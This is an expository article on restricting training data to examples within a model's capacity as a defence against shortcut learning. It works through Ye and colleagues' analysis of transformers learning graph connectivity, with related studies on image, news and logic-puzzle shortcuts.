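# Restricting training data to examples within a model's capacity, as a defence against shortcut learning

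## What are shortcuts, and which examples count as within a model's capacity?

Within-capacity restriction is a proposed way of choosing a machine-learning model's training data. The designers keep the examples that the model can solve by the intended method and remove or down-weight the rest. Training lowers a model's average error over all its examples, including any it cannot solve properly. On those, the model can lower its error only by learning a rule that guesses well from some accidental feature of the data, and that rule then also affects its answers on examples it could have solved. Without the unsolvable examples, the guessing rule should lower the error no further than the proper method does. The clearest statement of the idea is in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026), which calls it the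 "data lever". Ye and colleagues trained small networks to decide which points of a graph are connected, and report that restricting the training graphs in this way led the networks to the correct algorithm.

### Shortcuts and intended rules

An image classifier can learn the label "cow" from ordinary photographs. Most of the cows stand on grass, so a rule that detects grass predicts the label nearly as well as a rule that detects the animal. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use this example to introduce shortcut learning, the name they gave the phenomenon. Classifiers that do well on typical pictures miss a cow on a beach, and may label a green hillside with no animals "herd of grazing sheep".

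The *intended rule* is the rule the designers want the model to learn, and it is correct on every valid input. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on the training data but fails when conditions change. When the intended rule is an algorithm, researchers often call the shortcut a *heuristic*.

Ordinary testing does not distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. Practitioners usually split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part, so the test examples are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data, and they carry the same accidental regularities. Exposing the shortcut takes an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test, with examples from a different distribution. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always stood at the top right or bottom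 left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but dropped to random guessing once position no longer matched the category. The designers expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position.

Larger models and datasets have not eliminated the problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the object from photographs, filled in the hole, and tested six representative classifiers on the results. The classifiers still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. When the researchers pasted objects onto other backgrounds, the accuracy of all 35 models fell as the background became less related to the object,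 by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest match to the most distant. The models still relied more on the object than on the scene, since their accuracy was only 12 to 16 points lower on plain backgrounds than on the original photographs.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that unusual scenes made little difference to people's ability to recognise the main object. On an early version of the paper's set of generated scenes, human raters named the object 98.3% of the time when it stood alone and 97.3% when it stood among things that never accompany it in the training photographs. A fine-tuned classifier's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. On real photographs, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual combinations of objects ranged from 5.4 to 11.0 points, and was widest for a model trained on about two billion image–text pairs.

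In all these pictures the object is in plain view, so the model could have used the intended rule. In other datasets, the input lacks the information that the rule requires. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news in which every real article came from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject label separated the two classes perfectly. With that label and other giveaways removed, a simple text classifier still scored about 0.98 out of 1, mostly by relying on editorial style. Verma then tested the text classifiers on an independent set of fact-checked claims, where they ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. Verma notes that judging whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text. It follows that no text-only classifier could apply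 the intended rule to most of these articles, however long it trained.

Restricting training data to examples within a model's capacity addresses the news classifier's problem but helps the cow classifier much less. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that models pick up spurious features such as the background even in tasks that are easy to learn. They trace this failure to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation produces in the data. Removing unsolvable examples therefore eliminates only one of several sources of shortcuts.

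### Loss, gradient and layer

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, a large set of adjustable numbers. The *training loss* measures how wrong the model is on the training data with its present weights. For a single example the usual choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer: about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training loss is the average over all *N* examples:

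L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ −log pᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. A few confidently wrong answers can raise this average a lot, so a small share of very hard examples may matter.

The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. The loss is an average over examples, so the gradient is too. Each example pushes the weights in the direction that would lower its own loss, and the weights move in the direction of the sum of these pushes. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to correct answers, not on how the model reached them.

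Ye and colleagues work with *transformers*, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position of its input, such as a word in a sentence or a node in a graph, and updates these vectors in a fixed number of *layers*. In each layer, attention scores every pair of positions and gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the others. A small network processes the mixture, and the layer adds the result to the position's vector. Information can travel only so far in one layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning fits into a single pass. For their proofs, Ye and colleagues use a simplified version, the *disentangled transformer*, whose layers append their output to the vector instead of adding it. The vectors double in length at every layer, but the layers' outputs stay separate, so one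 can trace what each layer contributed.

### Three meanings of capacity

"Within a model's capacity" can refer to the architecture, to the training process or to the finished model.

*Expressive capacity* means the hardest examples for which some setting of the weights carries out the intended rule. It depends on the architecture, not on whether training finds those weights. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) uses "capacity" for what an architecture can represent and "learnability" for what gradient descent finds in practice. *Demonstrated capacity* means the hardest examples that a trained model solves reliably when tested.

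A transformer can fail to learn a function that it is able to represent. One example is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, cite earlier work proving that transformers can represent this function and other work showing that they fail to learn it in practice. The function is highly sensitive to its input, because flipping any single digit flips the answer. Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, the weight settings that compute functions of this kind occupy zero volume, so a random starting point almost surely misses them. The proof does not by itself establish where training will end up, but in their experiments the bias towards less sensitive functions persisted after training. They present the work as a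 first step towards an account of what optimisation can reach.

This sort of difficulty can arise even on a simple task. *Lost in Backpropagation*, a 2026 paper, uses an artificial language in which every sequence consists of one repeated symbol. A model with weights set by hand can handle a vocabulary of any size, but training becomes steadily harder as the vocabulary grows.

In one older study, whether the same problems count as within capacity depends on which of the three meanings is used. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested BERT, an early transformer language model, on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a list of facts, a list of if–then rules, and a statement that either follows from them or does not. A puzzle's depth is roughly the number of deductions that must be chained together. The researchers first set BERT's weights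 by hand so that each layer after the first performs one step of deduction, and this model solved every puzzle up to depth 10.

They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles of depth 0 to 6, generated in two ways. "Rule-priority" puzzles start from random facts and rules, from which the answers follow. "Label-priority" puzzles start from random answers, and the generator then draws facts and rules that agree with them. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set, and correct reasoning is the same for both. The accuracies (in per cent) were not:

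| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

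If the bar for "reliably" is 95%, the model trained on rule-priority puzzles has a demonstrated capacity of depth 6 on one test and depth 3 on the other. For the model trained on label-priority puzzles, the depths are 6 and 0. The architecture's expressive capacity is at least depth 10 in every row. According to Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent had found a collection of statistical cues, one of which is the number of rules. In rule-priority puzzles with more than 40 rules, the statement follows more often than not.

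This result is evidence against the simplest version of the proposal, because the BERT models learned shortcuts even though every training puzzle was well within their expressive capacity. Staying within that capacity is therefore not sufficient in general, and much must depend on which cues remain in the data. Demonstrated capacity is no safer as a guide, since a high score may itself come from the shortcut. For large language models, however, it is usually the only kind available, because no formula gives their expressive limit. Researchers instead estimate what a model can do from its *pass rate*, the share of its sampled attempts at a problem that are marked correct.

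### Within capacity and in-distribution

A capacity limit of any kind divides examples into *within-capacity* ones inside the limit, *at-capacity* ones exactly on it, and *beyond-capacity* ones past it. Being beyond capacity is different from being unlike the training data, as the graph task shows.

Ye and colleagues generate training graphs at random, including each possible link with a fixed probability. The capacity limit of their two-layer disentangled transformer is a distance of nine links between connected points. A graph in which two connected points lie ten links apart is an ordinary draw from the training distribution, but the model has no proper way of solving it. Two separate chains of ten points each contain no path longer than nine links, so a graph made of them is within the limit, but random generation hardly ever produces one. A standard two-layer transformer trained on unrestricted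 random graphs got almost none of these chain graphs entirely right, despite near-perfect accuracy on new random graphs.

In work on *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller body of text, "in-distribution" often means text that the model itself would be likely to write, as measured by the probability it assigns to that text. This need not depend on the make-up of any training set. "Probable under the model" is a less ambiguous name for this property, which also differs from being within the model's capacity. A model may be able to solve a problem but assign a low probability to a textbook's solution, because the textbook uses unfamiliar notation or skips steps that the model would write out. A fluent solution with a mistake in the middle may be wrong but highly probable under the model.

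The remaining questions are whether within-capacity restriction improves a model's behaviour on OOD tests, where a shortcut fails and the intended rule does not, and what it makes worse. Models learn a shortcut because it is often right in training, including on the hard examples that the restriction removes. A model without the shortcut may therefore score lower on hard examples similar to those in the training data. It will also have missed anything else it could have learned from the removed examples.

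## How do examples beyond a model's capacity teach it a shortcut?

When the intended rule cannot lower the loss on an example and a cruder rule can, gradient descent strengthens the cruder rule. Ye and colleagues formalize this argument for one task, graph connectivity, and one simplified transformer. They identify which weights carry out the correct algorithm and which carry out the shortcut, then work out which way each kind of training graph moves them. Their proofs support the claim that beyond-capacity graphs promote the shortcut more strongly than the claim that within-capacity graphs remove it.

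### Connectivity by matrix multiplication

The model receives a graph of *n* nodes, with links between some of them, and must predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. Nodes that can reach each other form a *component*. The distance between two connected nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the graph's *diameter* is the largest such distance within any component.

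The input is the *adjacency matrix* A, an *n* × *n* table with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if a link joins nodes *i* and *j*, and a 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if every node had a link to itself (a *self-loop*). For the three-node path 1–2–3, the matrix and its square are:

A = (1 1 0), (1 1 1), (0 1 1)

A² = (2 2 1), (2 3 2), (1 2 2)

Each bracket is one row. The entry for *i* and *j* in A^k is the number of *k*-step walks from *i* to *j*. Self-loops let a walk stay at a node for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the distance is *k* or less. The entry for nodes 1 and 3 is 0 in A and 1 in A², because the only two-step walk between them goes through node 2.

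Once *k* reaches the graph's diameter, an entry of A^k is positive exactly when the corresponding pair of nodes is connected, and this stays true for higher powers. The intended rule is therefore to compute a high enough power of A and check which entries are positive. This rule gives the right answer on every graph.

### Each layer triples the reach

The disentangled transformer, which appends each layer's output instead of adding it, comes from 2023 work by Friedman and colleagues. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), it also has no small network after the attention step and scores pairs of positions with one weight matrix instead of the standard transformer's two.

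Appending outputs loses less generality than one might expect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as equivalent to adding outputs in a vector so long that they hardly overlap. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, state that the disentangled design is formally equivalent to ordinary transformers built only from attention layers. Their version rescales each position's attention scores to add up to 1 and lets a position draw only on earlier ones. Ye and colleagues' model does neither, so the equivalence does not automatically carry over to it. The equivalence also does not cover the small networks in real transformers.

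Their model starts from h = [I | A], the identity matrix placed beside the adjacency matrix. Row *i* of h contains a marker for node *i* followed by a list of its neighbours. Each layer then lengthens h:

new h = [ h | (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h ]

W is the layer's weight matrix, hᵀ is h with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The product h W hᵀ gives every pair of nodes an attention score, and multiplying that product by h mixes the nodes' rows in proportion to those scores. After the last layer, the model splits h into *n* × *n* blocks and adds them up, and the entry for *i* and *j* in the sum is that pair's final score. Ye and colleagues call the model *perfect* on a graph if every connected pair scores above 0 and every unconnected pair scores exactly 0.

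The simplest choice of weights already yields the algorithm. If W is the identity matrix, it drops out of the product, and the first layer computes:

h hᵀ = I + A²

h hᵀ h = [ I + A² | A + A³ ]

One layer therefore turns A into A³. Because h occurs three times in the product, a layer that receives A^m can produce A^(3m). Suppose each node's row lists every node within m links. Two nodes get a positive attention score if their lists overlap, which can happen when they are up to 2m links apart. The first node then copies the second node's list, which extends another m links. Two layers reach 9 links and three layers reach 27. For any L, there is an L-layer model that is perfect on every graph of diameter up to 3^L.

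Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues had already proved that the number of layers needed to solve connectivity grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The new theorem gives an exact figure in terms of the graph's diameter.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no L-layer model of this kind can do better if none of its weights are negative and the graph has at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 nodes. Every such model then fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

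The proof has two cases, depending on whether the model ever gives a positive attention score to two nodes in different components. If it does so in some graph, nothing can cancel that score, because there are no negative numbers, and a group of at most 4·3^(L−1) nodes is enough to produce it. Copying this group into a new graph and adding a chain of another 3^L + 2 nodes beside it gives the required diameter, and the model still joins two separate components. Adding the two node counts gives the size condition.

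If a model never joins nodes that have no path between them, information spreads only along links, and its range at most triples with each layer. After L layers, that range is at most 3^L links, so the two ends of a chain with 3^L + 1 links score 0 although they are connected. Under the theorem's conditions, a model must either join some nodes that have no path between them or miss some connected pairs that are far apart.

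The size condition requires at least 9 nodes for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three. Ye and colleagues' one-layer and three-layer experiments use graphs of 8 and 64 nodes, each one node too small, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. However, the condition may be stricter than necessary. Their trained two- and three-layer models still became unreliable beyond 3^L links, even though the weights could be negative.

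### The algorithmic and heuristic channels

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. If someone swaps the names of nodes 2 and 5, the answers should swap accordingly and otherwise stay the same. Ye and colleagues require this not only of the final output but of every layer, and prove that the requirement leaves very little freedom in the weights. If one cuts W into *n* × *n* blocks, each block must have a single value all along its diagonal and a single value everywhere else. It follows that

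W = M ⊗ I + B ⊗ J

Here J is the *n* × *n* matrix filled with ones, and M and B are small matrices with one entry per block. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry *m* of M becomes the block *m*·I, and each entry *b* of B becomes the block *b*·J. (Ye and colleagues write A with a layer number for M, which is easy to confuse with the adjacency matrix.) In a one-layer model on eight nodes, W has 256 entries, but M and B have only four each. Random graphs have no preferred node numbering either, so once the weights have this form, the average gradient keeps them in it.

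For the first layer, the attention score of nodes *i* and *k* is the sum of two parts. M contributes the entry for *i* and *k* in

m₁₁ I + (m₁₂ + m₂₁) A + m₂₂ A²

and B contributes

b₁₁ + b₁₂ dₖ + b₂₁ dᵢ + b₂₂ dᵢ dₖ

where dᵢ is the *degree* of node *i*, the number of its links including the self-loop.

The part with M is the *algorithmic channel*. It combines a node's neighbourhood with those of nearby nodes, which builds up powers of A. The entry for two nodes in different components is 0 in every power of A, so this channel can never mark them as connected.

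The part with B is the *heuristic channel*. It multiplies degrees, or adds a constant, regardless of which nodes the links connect. In deeper layers it also multiplies the numbers of longer walks that start from each node. On random graphs, it is reasonable to guess that two nodes with high degrees are connected by a path. Unless links are very scarce, most nodes belong to one large component and the rest have few links or none, so two nodes with many links each are probably both in the large component. Ye and colleagues give a counterexample of two separate *cliques*, groups in which every node has a link to every other. All the degrees are high, yet no path leads from one clique to the other.

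Ye and colleagues prove that when a model reaches its full capacity, the part of W that determines its attention must belong entirely to the algorithmic channel. The result applies to a model with nonnegative weights whose output respects renumbering and which gives positive scores to exactly the pairs within 3^L links, on every graph of sufficient size. The proof first sets to zero any weights that never affect the output. If the remaining weights used degrees, the model would join separate components in some graph.

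### One link added or removed

A one-layer model and the five-node path 1–2–3–4–5 show how a beyond-capacity example promotes the shortcut. One layer reaches 3 links, but the end nodes are 4 links apart. The first row of A³ is 4, 5, 3, 1, 0, and the first row of A⁴ is 9, 12, 9, 4, 1. The entry for nodes 1 and 5 first becomes positive in the fourth power, which one layer cannot compute, so the algorithmic channel scores this pair 0 whatever the values in M.

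The heuristic channel can score it above 0. To keep the arithmetic short, set every entry of B to zero except *b* = b₂₂, which multiplies the two degrees. When the layer has mixed the rows and the model has added up the blocks, this term raises the score of *i* and *j* by *b* · Dᵢⱼ, where

Dᵢⱼ = (dᵢ / n) · (dⱼ + the total degree of j and its neighbours)

The degrees along the path are 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. For *i* = 5 and *j* = 1, the formula gives (2/5) · (2 + 2 + 3) = 2.8. Any positive *b* therefore gives the pair a positive score and lowers its loss, which nothing in M can do.

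Cutting the link between nodes 3 and 4 leaves a three-node path and a two-node path, so no path leads from node 5 to node 1. The score for *i* = 5 and *j* = 1 is still 2.8*b*, because the cut does not change the degree of node 5, node 1 or node 1's only neighbour. (The model's scores need not be symmetric. With *i* = 1 and *j* = 5, the score falls from 2.8*b* to 2.4*b*.) All the other pairs on opposite sides of the cut also get positive scores.

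Allowing the other three entries of B to vary does not help, because they also depend only on the degrees. A one-layer model with weights of this form must give nodes 5 and 1 the same score in both graphs, although the correct answers are opposite. To get the cut graph right, which is within its capacity, it must get the end nodes of the uncut graph wrong.

### Penalty and reward

Training settles this conflict through the gradient. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the model converts a score *z* into a probability of connection,

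p = 1 − e^(−αz)

where α is a positive constant. For an unconnected pair, the loss is −log(1 − *p*), which equals α*z*, so it rises at the constant rate α as the score rises. For a connected pair, the loss is −log *p*, and it falls at the rate α(1 − *p*)/*p*. This rate is 19α at *p* = 0.05, α at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01α at *p* = 0.99. A connected pair that the model has barely begun to recognise therefore pulls on the weights far harder than one it has nearly learned.

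Strengthening the heuristic channel never lowers any pair's score, since all the numbers involved are nonnegative. If Dᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score of *i* and *j* rises as B grows in some direction, the slope of the loss in that direction is

α · average over graphs of [ Σ Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs − Σ Dᵢⱼ · (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ over connected pairs ]

Ye and colleagues call the sum over unconnected pairs the penalty and the sum over connected pairs the reward. Gradient descent shrinks B when the penalty is larger, a case they call the *dominance condition*, and increases B when the reward is larger.

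The balance between reward and penalty changes during training, even for a single graph. In the cut graph, the Dᵢⱼ of the unconnected pairs add up to 36, and those of the connected pairs add up to 43.2 (counting each node's pairing with itself). If the model gives all the connected pairs the same probability *p*, the reward is 43.2 · (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is larger than the penalty of 36 until *p* passes about 0.55. The cut graph therefore strengthens the shortcut at the start of training, even though it is within capacity and contradicts the shortcut.

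Ye and colleagues therefore divide training into two phases. In the first, which lasted about 200 of the 10,000 steps in their one-layer run, both channels grow because the model underestimates connected pairs of every kind and either channel can raise their scores. By the second phase, the model has learned the easy connected pairs, so they supply almost no reward. If the training graphs are mostly within capacity, the penalty from unconnected pairs then drives B towards zero. But connected pairs beyond the model's reach still reward B, because the algorithmic channel gives them a score of 0 and only B can raise it. The shortcut therefore appears early with or without beyond-capacity graphs, but these graphs keep it in place.

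Another theorem gives the direction in which each graph pushes a model whose heuristic channel is at zero. The table combines this theorem with the lemmas it depends on. A pair is *saturated* when the model already predicts it with full confidence.

| Training graph | Strengthening the algorithmic channel | Strengthening the heuristic channel |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, within capacity | Lowers the loss until all pairs are saturated | Lowers the loss until all pairs are saturated |
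| Disconnected, within capacity | Lowers the loss until all connected pairs are saturated | Raises the loss if the penalty outweighs the reward |
| Connected, beyond capacity | Lowers the loss, but only through pairs within reach | Lowers the loss |
| Disconnected, beyond capacity | Lowers the loss, but only through pairs within reach | Raises or lowers the loss, depending on the balance |

The result for a whole training set depends on the mixture. Take one made up only of the uncut path and the cut one. Suppose the algorithmic channel has already saturated every connected pair within its reach, so that only *b* can still change. Each uncut path then supplies a reward of 2 · 2.8 · (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to its end nodes. Each cut graph supplies a penalty of 36. The value of *b* settles where the two balance, in proportion to how common each graph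 is:

| Share of uncut paths in the training set | Probability of connection given to the end nodes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 58.3% |

In the cut graph, the model gives nodes 5 and 1 the same probability, which is an error there. These numbers come from a tiny case, but they show that the shortcut grows gradually with the share of beyond-capacity graphs, not suddenly at a threshold. Even a small share leaves some of the shortcut in place, because as *b* approaches zero, so does the end nodes' probability, and the reward for raising it grows without limit. (The proofs set a tiny minimum for *p* to keep the logarithm finite, so in principle *b* could still reach zero if beyond-capacity graphs were extremely rare.) In theory, then, removing all of these graphs allows B to reach exactly zero, whereas making them rarer leaves B small, which may be harmless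 in practice.

### Conditions for suppressing the shortcut

Keeping training examples within the model's capacity does not by itself penalise the shortcut. Suppose every training graph is connected and has a diameter of at most 3^L. The correct answer is then "connected" for every pair, so a model that always gives this answer has almost no loss, and nothing in the data shrinks the heuristic channel. Disconnected graphs suppress the channel because they are *shortcut-conflicting examples*, meaning training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

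Ye and colleagues assume that disconnected graphs occur with positive probability. This assumption is weak, since it holds for random graphs whenever the chance of each link is below 1. It does not guarantee a penalty of any particular size. With 8 nodes and a one-in-five chance of each link, as in one of their experiments, a graph has on average 1.7 nodes with no links, so disconnected graphs are common. With 20 nodes and an even chance of each link, only about one graph in 26,000 is disconnected. Almost all of these dense graphs are well within the capacity of a two-layer model, so restricting the data by diameter would change almost nothing.

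Restricting the training data can even remove some of the penalty on the shortcut. A filter on diameter discards a graph with one long chain and a separate small component, because the graph is beyond the model's capacity. The long chain rewards the shortcut, but the graph's unconnected pairs penalise it. Whether discarding the graph helps the model depends on which effect is larger. A designer who wanted to follow the theory closely would discard connected beyond-capacity graphs first, and would check that enough disconnected graphs remained.

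Other work also suggests that the make-up of the data matters. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, BERT learned shortcuts from logic puzzles that were all within its expressive capacity. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with specially constructed training examples. Transformers that reached 100% accuracy on these examples could search almost any graph correctly. They searched from all the graph's nodes at once, much as a power of the adjacency matrix A covers every pair of nodes at once.

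The dominance condition is a larger gap in the argument. Ye and colleagues assume it rather than deriving it from the training distribution. The penalty and the reward both depend, through Dᵢⱼ and *p*, on the weights at the end of training, so nobody can verify the condition by inspecting the data beforehand. The theorem also doesn't specify what share of within-capacity graphs would be enough to satisfy it. Even the result for a single disconnected graph within capacity depends on the condition and comes close to restating it: strengthening the shortcut raises the loss if the penalty outweighs the reward. The result for connected beyond-capacity graphs doesn't need the condition. It requires only one unsaturated pair whose score the heuristic channel can raise, and a pair beyond the model's reach meets that requirement.

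Ye and colleagues separately analyse convergence under *projected gradient descent*, which resets any negative weight to zero after each step. They add a small penalty proportional to the squares of the weights to keep the weights from growing forever. The analysis assumes that the steps are small, that the loss is averaged over all possible random graphs rather than a finite sample, and that the weights start in the form M ⊗ I + B ⊗ J. Under these conditions, every *limit point* of training is stationary. A limit point is a setting of the weights to which training keeps returning, ever more closely. Stationary means that each weight is either positive with a slope of zero, or zero with a slope that does not push it upward.

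If the dominance condition holds at such a point, B must be zero there. A positive B would require a total slope of zero, but the penalty outweighs the reward, and the regularization on large weights pushes in the same direction. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the lowest possible loss, or that it settles on one limit point instead of drifting between several. Ye and colleagues point out that drifting would be harmless if the dominance condition holds at all of them.

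Setting the heuristic channel to zero also does not guarantee a correct algorithm. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model with B at zero reaches its full capacity of 3^L, but the lemma they cite establishes only that such a model never joins nodes more than 3^L links apart, not that it finds every pair within that distance. In the one-layer case, a reach of 3 depends on the entry m₂₂, since the other entries of M produce no power above A². If the training graphs contain connected nodes 3 links apart, which is the limit of this model's capacity, m₂₂ must be positive at any stationary point, because those pairs would otherwise score 0 and raising m₂₂ would lower the loss. If no training graph has a diameter above 2, the data does not require m₂₂ to be positive.

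The theory also allows only one family of shortcuts. Because it requires nonnegative weights and layers that treat all nodes alike, anything other than the matrix-power algorithm must be some combination of degrees and walk counts. Ye and colleagues report that disentangled transformers came close to this two-channel form even when trained without these restrictions. But a standard transformer has small networks that the disentangled version lacks, and these could combine a node's features in ways that fit neither channel.

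## Does removing those examples make the model learn the correct algorithm?

For small transformers trained on graph connectivity, removing graphs beyond the model's capacity had roughly the effect that the theory predicts. When Ye and colleagues removed training graphs with a diameter above 9, a standard two-layer transformer learned to solve two-chain graphs, which it failed without this restriction, and did better on graphs of two separate cliques. The improvement was limited to distances that two layers can cover. Tests on a one-layer model suggest that the diameter cut-off can be too low as well as too high.

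### Failure on chains and cliques

The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each of the 190 possible links had an 8% chance of being present. Ye and colleagues generated 1 billion graphs and used each only once, so the model could gain little by memorising them. On average, a graph had about 15 links and about four nodes with no links. Nearly all the graphs were therefore disconnected, so the training set had many that could penalise the shortcut.

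The main measure is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of graphs on which the model gets every pair of nodes right. A 20-node graph has 400 entries to predict, and a model that got 99% of them right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve fewer than 2% of graphs completely. A model can therefore score near zero and still get many entries right. On two chains of equal length, a model that marked every pair as connected would get half the entries right but score zero.

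The trained model's exact-match accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs, but nearly zero on graphs made of either two separate 10-node chains or two separate 10-node cliques. Ye and colleagues searched extensively for better training settings and added more layers, but neither helped.

Any rule based on degrees fails on both tests, since even in the two chains only the four end nodes differ in degree from the rest. The chain graph has 18 links, an ordinary number for these training graphs, and random generation should produce about three such graphs in a billion. The clique graph has 90 links, six times the training average, and would essentially never occur. It is also trivial to solve, because the correct output is identical to the input matrix. Every connected pair already has a direct link, so distance cannot explain a failure on this test.

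### The limit in trained models

Ye and colleagues also measured how far apart two connected nodes can be before a trained model becomes unreliable. A two-layer disentangled transformer, trained on graphs of 24 nodes (20 according to the paper's appendix), was at least 99% accurate on held-out pairs up to 9 links apart, but not on more distant pairs. With three layers and 64 nodes, the limit was 27 links. Both limits match the theory. The standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links, but with a threshold of 95% accuracy instead of 99%.

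The standard model was thus reliable at 9 links on random graphs, yet it failed on two chains whose longest distance is 9 links. The two results are compatible because the distance test includes only connected pairs, so a model that marked every pair as connected would pass at every distance. The shortcut wrongly marks nodes in separate components as connected, but the test never counts this error because those nodes have no distance between them.

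### Training without the beyond-capacity graphs

Ye and colleagues tested the remedy by training the standard two-layer model again, changing only the training data to exclude graphs with a diameter above 9. This filter removes at most 18% of the graphs, because any graph over the limit contains at least one shortest path of exactly ten links, and the expected number of such paths in one of these random graphs is below 0.18. Since the supply of new graphs is practically unlimited, the model still trains on the same amount of data, but with a somewhat different mixture of graphs.

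The model trained on the restricted graphs solved the two-chain graphs, while the one trained on unrestricted graphs still failed. The restricted model also did better on the two cliques. Ye and colleagues plot accuracy over a million training steps but don't state final values.

The two-chain graphs are exactly at the model's limit, so the model has become more robust to a new kind of graph, not better at handling longer paths.

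Ye and colleagues say the model learns "the exact algorithm". For the standard transformer, the evidence is its behaviour on two families of graphs with two equal-sized components. A model that applied the matrix-power rule up to 9 links would pass both tests, but so might a model that used some other rule that separates components well. The result shows that the filter removed a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence about which rule the model learned instead.

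The evidence from disentangled transformers is more direct, because their weights can be split into the algorithmic and heuristic channels. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on a fixed set of 4,096 graphs with 8 nodes. They found the combination M ⊗ I + B ⊗ J closest to the trained weights and calculated each part's share of the weights' total squared size. On unrestricted graphs, the heuristic share first rose and then fell, leaving a mixture of the two. When they restricted the graphs to a diameter of 3 or less, the algorithmic share reached nearly 100%, and the heuristic part hardly grew. This result is slightly stronger than the theory guarantees, since the theory allows both channels to grow early in training. The shares measure the weights' size, not their influence on the answers, so a small heuristic share could in principle still cause errors.

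### A cut-off that is too low or too high

If graphs beyond the model's capacity cause the problem, a cautious designer might set the cut-off well below the limit. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models, whose limit is a diameter of 3, on 8-node graphs with a diameter of at most 2, 3 or 4, or with no restriction. They repeated the comparison for link probabilities up to 0.5 and tested each model on pairs of chains of length *k* = 2 or 3.

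A maximum diameter of 3 gave the best overall result, with good accuracy on both chain lengths. With a maximum of 2, the models solved the chains with *k* = 2 but failed on those with *k* = 3. With a maximum of 4, one link over the limit, they had poor accuracy on both, and the heuristic channel returned to handle the pairs beyond the models' capacity. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model needs training data that includes graphs at its capacity and excludes those beyond it.

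The paper describes the failure at a maximum of 2 as an inability to generalise to greater lengths, but whether that is correct depends on what *k* counts. The paper defines *k* as the number of nodes in each chain, and a three-node chain has only two links. If that definition holds here, the models failed at a distance that their training graphs contained, which the theory does not explain. If *k* counts links in this experiment, the models failed at distance 3, where the theory predicts failure.

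Whether the models learn the algorithm also depends on how dense the graphs are. With a maximum diameter of 3, the one-layer models learned it when the probability of each link was between about 0.1 and 0.32. The theory offers a plausible explanation for both limits. In sparser graphs, paths of three links are rare, so few training examples are at the limit of the models' capacity. Denser graphs seldom penalise the shortcut. For example, when the probability of each link is 0.5, only about 6% of 8-node graphs contain a node with no links.

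The deeper models' failure on 20-node graphs is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the 3^L limit holds for standard transformers, a three-layer model can cover 27 links, and a 20-node graph has a diameter of at most 19. Its training set therefore contains no beyond-capacity graphs even without a filter, yet Ye and colleagues report that none of the deeper models generalised. The training set also contains no at-capacity graphs. Ye and colleagues conclude from the one-layer tests that extra depth does not by itself produce an algorithm.

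That explanation seems incomplete. The two-chain test only requires connecting nodes up to 9 links apart, and random 20-node graphs contain pairs that far apart, so a deeper model would not have to generalise to longer distances. Something other than beyond-capacity graphs must have kept the model failing, as with BERT's shortcuts on logic puzzles.

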